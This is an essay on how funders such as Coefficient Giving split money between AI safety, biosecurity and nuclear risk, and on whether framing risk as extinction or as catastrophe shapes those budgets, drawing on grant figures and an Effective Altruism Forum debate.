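Experiments on messages can show what people say they would support. Budgets show what organisations have actually chosen to fund, although funders define their categories differently and the totals are easy to misread. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments for two hazards:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
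|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people to work on a problem, so the AI row covers more than research. The technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger. The organisation's 2025 giving to AI safety could therefore be put at either $157 million or $351 million, depending on what is counted. The figures in the table are commitments, and some of the grants will be paid out over two or three years.

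Nuclear risk gets far less from donors than AI does. Christian Ruhl estimates that the whole nuclear field receives $32 million a year, and Coefficient Giving committed eleven times that amount to its AI work in August 2026 alone. Resilience gets even less, judging by the roughly $4.5 million that Founders Pledge traced to emergency food.

### Research, campaigning and staff

Coefficient Giving doesn't divide these totals into direct work and advocacy, but the AI grants it singles out mostly pay for research. Its largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. It also describes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Resolution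 and Redwood account for about three-quarters of the combined amount.

Coefficient Giving chose which grants to publicise, so these may not be typical. It also has a team working on AI policy in Washington. Still, its largest commitment is to the kind of research that MIRI stopped relying on when it began campaigning for a halt.

The biosecurity money also goes largely to direct work. Berger's letter lists four aims: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of infection, systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and rapid development of treatments and vaccines. In 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals to prevent engineered threats and to respond if prevention fails. Most of these measures would help in a pandemic that killed a third of humanity as well as in one that could kill everyone.

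People are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work, and Berger planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation in 2026. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company instead. Training programmes take years to produce experienced staff. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

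### How criteria become rankings

Coefficient Giving's choice of hazards goes back to 2014, when Berger compared the candidates by importance, crowdedness and tractability. He called his order tentative.

| Hazard | Berger's view in 2014 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological weapons | First choice | A credible threat already, with worse ones possible, and little money from foundations |
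| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Second choice | Possible need for it if climate change is worse than expected, and only about $10 million a year for research |
| Artificial intelligence | Possible third choice, with less money | Potentially extreme harm, but most AI researchers weren't worried |
| Nuclear weapons | Not a leading candidate | Comparable harm, but more money from other donors |
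| Large volcanic eruptions | Not a leading candidate | Hard to predict and impossible to prevent |
| Asteroids | Not a leading candidate | NASA had already found 93% of the near-Earth ones large enough to threaten a global catastrophe |
| Antibiotic resistance | Not a leading candidate | Humanity survived without antibiotics until about 1940 |

The last row, on antibiotic resistance, shows most clearly how framing can affect a ranking. Antibiotic resistance kills people every year, so a funder who counted expected deaths would have to take it seriously. But Berger was looking for threats to humanity's long-term course, and a return to the medicine of 1930 would not end civilisation. He also expected others to act as the problem grew.

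Berger thought nuclear war could do as much harm as his leading candidates, but he passed it over because American philanthropists were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on it, compared with single-digit millions at most on any of the hazards he preferred. That argument no longer favours AI, because one funder now expects to commit more than thirty times as much to AI in a year as Ruhl's estimate for all nuclear work. If neglectedness were the only criterion, the next dollar should go to nuclear work.

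Giving What We Can, which advises donors, renamed its page "Safeguarding the long-term future" to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. It says the new name matches the causes and charities it had come to recommend. Much of the argument stayed the same, and the organisation still tells donors that these threats affect everyone who could ever live. It also uses an example from Toby Ord to show how neglected they are. As of 2016, the international body that upholds the ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

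Giving What We Can's page covers pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons. It has no current recommendations on climate change because it removed its earlier ones after reviewing the evaluators whose advice it relies on, and that review is still going on. The removal isn't a judgement that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. Giving What We Can even suggests better-understood risks such as climate change to donors who want to feel confident that their money makes a concrete difference.

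### A vote on extinction

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week about how to use the next available person or dollar. Readers voted on a statement in Tremlett's announcement that extra effort does more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They placed their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

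A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which put most work on AI alignment on the side of improving the future.

Tremlett (2025) collected the voters' comments in *Discussion Thread*. William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and voted against, although he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. Greg Colbourn also worried most about AI, but he disagreed with Cotton-Barratt and argued for the extinction side because he expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone soon unless somebody stopped it.

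Tremlett admitted that the definition of extinction was becoming a problem. He considered changing it so that a takeover by an AI with no moral value would count as extinction if humans died out. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagreed about moral value would then disagree about what extinction meant.

*Best of*, the forum's round-up of the week, includes a picture of the final vote. I wouldn't read much into the distribution, since some voters were answering a question about humans and others a question about all intelligent life. The comments are more informative. Many people favoured work on extinction because they doubted that anyone could predictably improve the distant future. Derek Shiller argued for the other side, saying that most people already have reason to fear extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future.

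Some participants doubted that the choice mattered in practice. Peter Wildeford pointed out that much policy work on catastrophic risk covers many dangers besides extinction. The forum user jackva argued that few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, and that debating the trade-off in public could alienate potential allies. Dan Keys compared the problem to a serious car crash, which people want to avoid because it might kill them and because it might ruin their lives.

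A lot of AI safety work would make a takeover less likely whether or not it killed everyone. Hutchinson gives defence against AI-enabled biological attacks as an exception, because it does more to prevent extinction than to stop a small group from seizing power. In the comments on her post, Tobias Häberli describes a new biodefence fellowship at his organisation, Pivotal, as more narrowly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects.

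### The move away from extinction

By May 2026, Hutchinson thought longtermists had shifted a good deal of their attention from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. This puzzled her because she doubted that anything except preventing extinction would have lasting effects. Her post gives several reasons the shift might be justified.

AI alignment looks more promising than some people had expected. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that an AI would not be able to understand human goals at all. Present systems can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person may add less.

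The risk of someone using AI to seize power also depends on how fast AI progresses. Nobody would have time to plan if AI went from useless to superintelligent in a few days, and governments could adapt if progress took many decades. Hutchinson thinks the actual pace may be too fast for governments to adapt but slow enough for a few people to see the opportunity and prepare. She also considers the US federal government unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected.

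She then asks whether people changed their minds for reasons largely unrelated to the evidence. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the ambitions of people in the industry more vivid, even to those who already knew about them. American politics became more divided, which made protecting democracy feel more urgent. AI safety also attracted allies who don't share longtermists' concern for the distant future. Many of them find a power grab more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise the risk of a power grab.

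Hutchinson now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the mood around her. Häberli agrees that there was a shift over the previous two years, but he remembers more discussion of positive long-term futures a decade ago, followed by a period of unusual concern about extinction. If he is right, part of what Hutchinson noticed is a return to an older pattern. Ben Millwood's simpler explanation, based on his own experience, is that he came across extinction first because it was the simplest idea, and added other dangers as he thought about the details.

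MacAskill gave some evidence for the shift in a reply to Hutchinson. He had asked people at the Existential Security Summit in February to rank causes for a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. Governance after AGI and the effects of AI on how people reason and coordinate tied for third, and biological risk came fifth of nine. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not representative.

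The ranking is also weak evidence of which danger the respondents thought was greatest. MacAskill guesses that, within the effective altruism and AI safety communities, AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on concentration of power, after adjusting for quality. Suppose 1,000 people work on misaligned AI and 50 on concentration of power. One more person increases the workforce by 0.1% in the first field and 2% in the second. If the problems are equally tractable, concentration of power would be the better choice for that person even if it were nearly twenty times less important.

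### Whether framing moves the money

Framing affects which hazards a funder considers, as in the case of antibiotic resistance, but its effect on how much money each of those hazards receives is harder to establish.

The growth of Coefficient Giving's AI work is evidence against a simple version of that claim. In 2014, Berger and Holden Karnofsky disagreed about AI while using the same broad definition of global catastrophic risk. By 2025, AI was getting more than five times as much money as biosecurity. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's letter that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He kept half-expecting progress to slow, but it didn't. The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, while he was working on other causes, so his change of mind can't explain why that funding started. But it shows that beliefs about AI can change how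 a funder ranks causes even when its view of which outcomes count stays the same.

Spending also depends on how much money and how many good projects are available. AI received 85% of combined AI and biosecurity funding in 2024 and 84% in 2025, while the total more than doubled. That looks more like a growing budget than a new view of which hazard is worse. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to set budgets so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. Under this rule, an area with promising new projects can receive more money even if nobody changes their mind about extinction. In early 2025 its technical team concluded that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked funding and talent more than useful ideas. The team's giving more than tripled that year.

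Donors' plans can change quickly. In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving might not dramatically increase its AI giving that year, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations that could grow later. By August, its AI giving was on track to nearly triple. Its reasons included shorter forecasts for transformative AI and a possible wave of new donors. Its main backer, Good Ventures, also wanted to give faster. A staff shortage may also have favoured AI, since one $160 million grant takes much less work than a hundred small ones, but Coefficient Giving doesn't claim this.

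The budgets can't settle the question. The table compares AI with two other hazards, using the tournament's median forecasts and the spending figures for 2025.

| Measure | AI compared with engineered pandemics | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' chance of catastrophe | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Experts' chance of extinction | 3 times | 5.5 times |
| Superforecasters' chance of catastrophe | 2.7 times | About half |
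| Superforecasters' chance of extinction | 38 times | 5 times |
| Money | 5.4 times | 11 times |

The AI figure covers only Coefficient Giving, while the nuclear figure is Ruhl's estimate for the whole field. Funders also have no reason to spend in exact proportion to risk. Even so, the first column shows that a budget is weak evidence of how a funder frames risk. A funder who trusted the experts could choose roughly the present split between AI and biosecurity whether it cared about extinction or about catastrophes with survivors.

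The second column looks more like how people who fear extinction would divide the money, since dividing it by the chance of catastrophe alone would give nuclear war a much larger share. But donors may also leave nuclear war to governments, or doubt that their money can influence it. Such considerations seem to have mattered to the superforecasters, who favoured nuclear risk when assuming no existing spending but AI when adding to existing spending.

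An experiment could separate the effect of framing from the effect of beliefs about probability. Researchers could give a hundred grantmakers the same forecasts, list of projects and imaginary budget. They would ask half, chosen at random, to minimise the chance of extinction, and the other half to minimise the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Any large difference between the two groups' budgets would be due to the outcome they were asked to prevent. The experiment would show how framing can affect budgets, but not how often it affects real grants.

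For real grants, funders could record their forecasts before each budget decision. If AI's share of the budget rose after their estimate of AI risk rose, while the outcome they were trying to prevent stayed the same, beliefs would be the better explanation. A new donor who let the funder choose the causes would help to test the influence of donors' preferences. If the shares hardly changed when that money arrived, earlier donors' wishes had probably not been limiting the shares of some causes. If biosecurity's share jumped after a funder hired more biosecurity staff, the shortage of staff had probably been limiting it.

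Rejected proposals would be even more useful, because a list of grants shows only the projects that were funded. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. Researchers could compare funders' rejection rates for projects that help only against extinction, such as a sealed refuge, with those for projects of similar cost and quality that also help in smaller disasters, such as a stockpile of respirators. If funders who speak mainly about extinction treat refuges no more favourably than other funders do, the framing probably has little effect on their grants.
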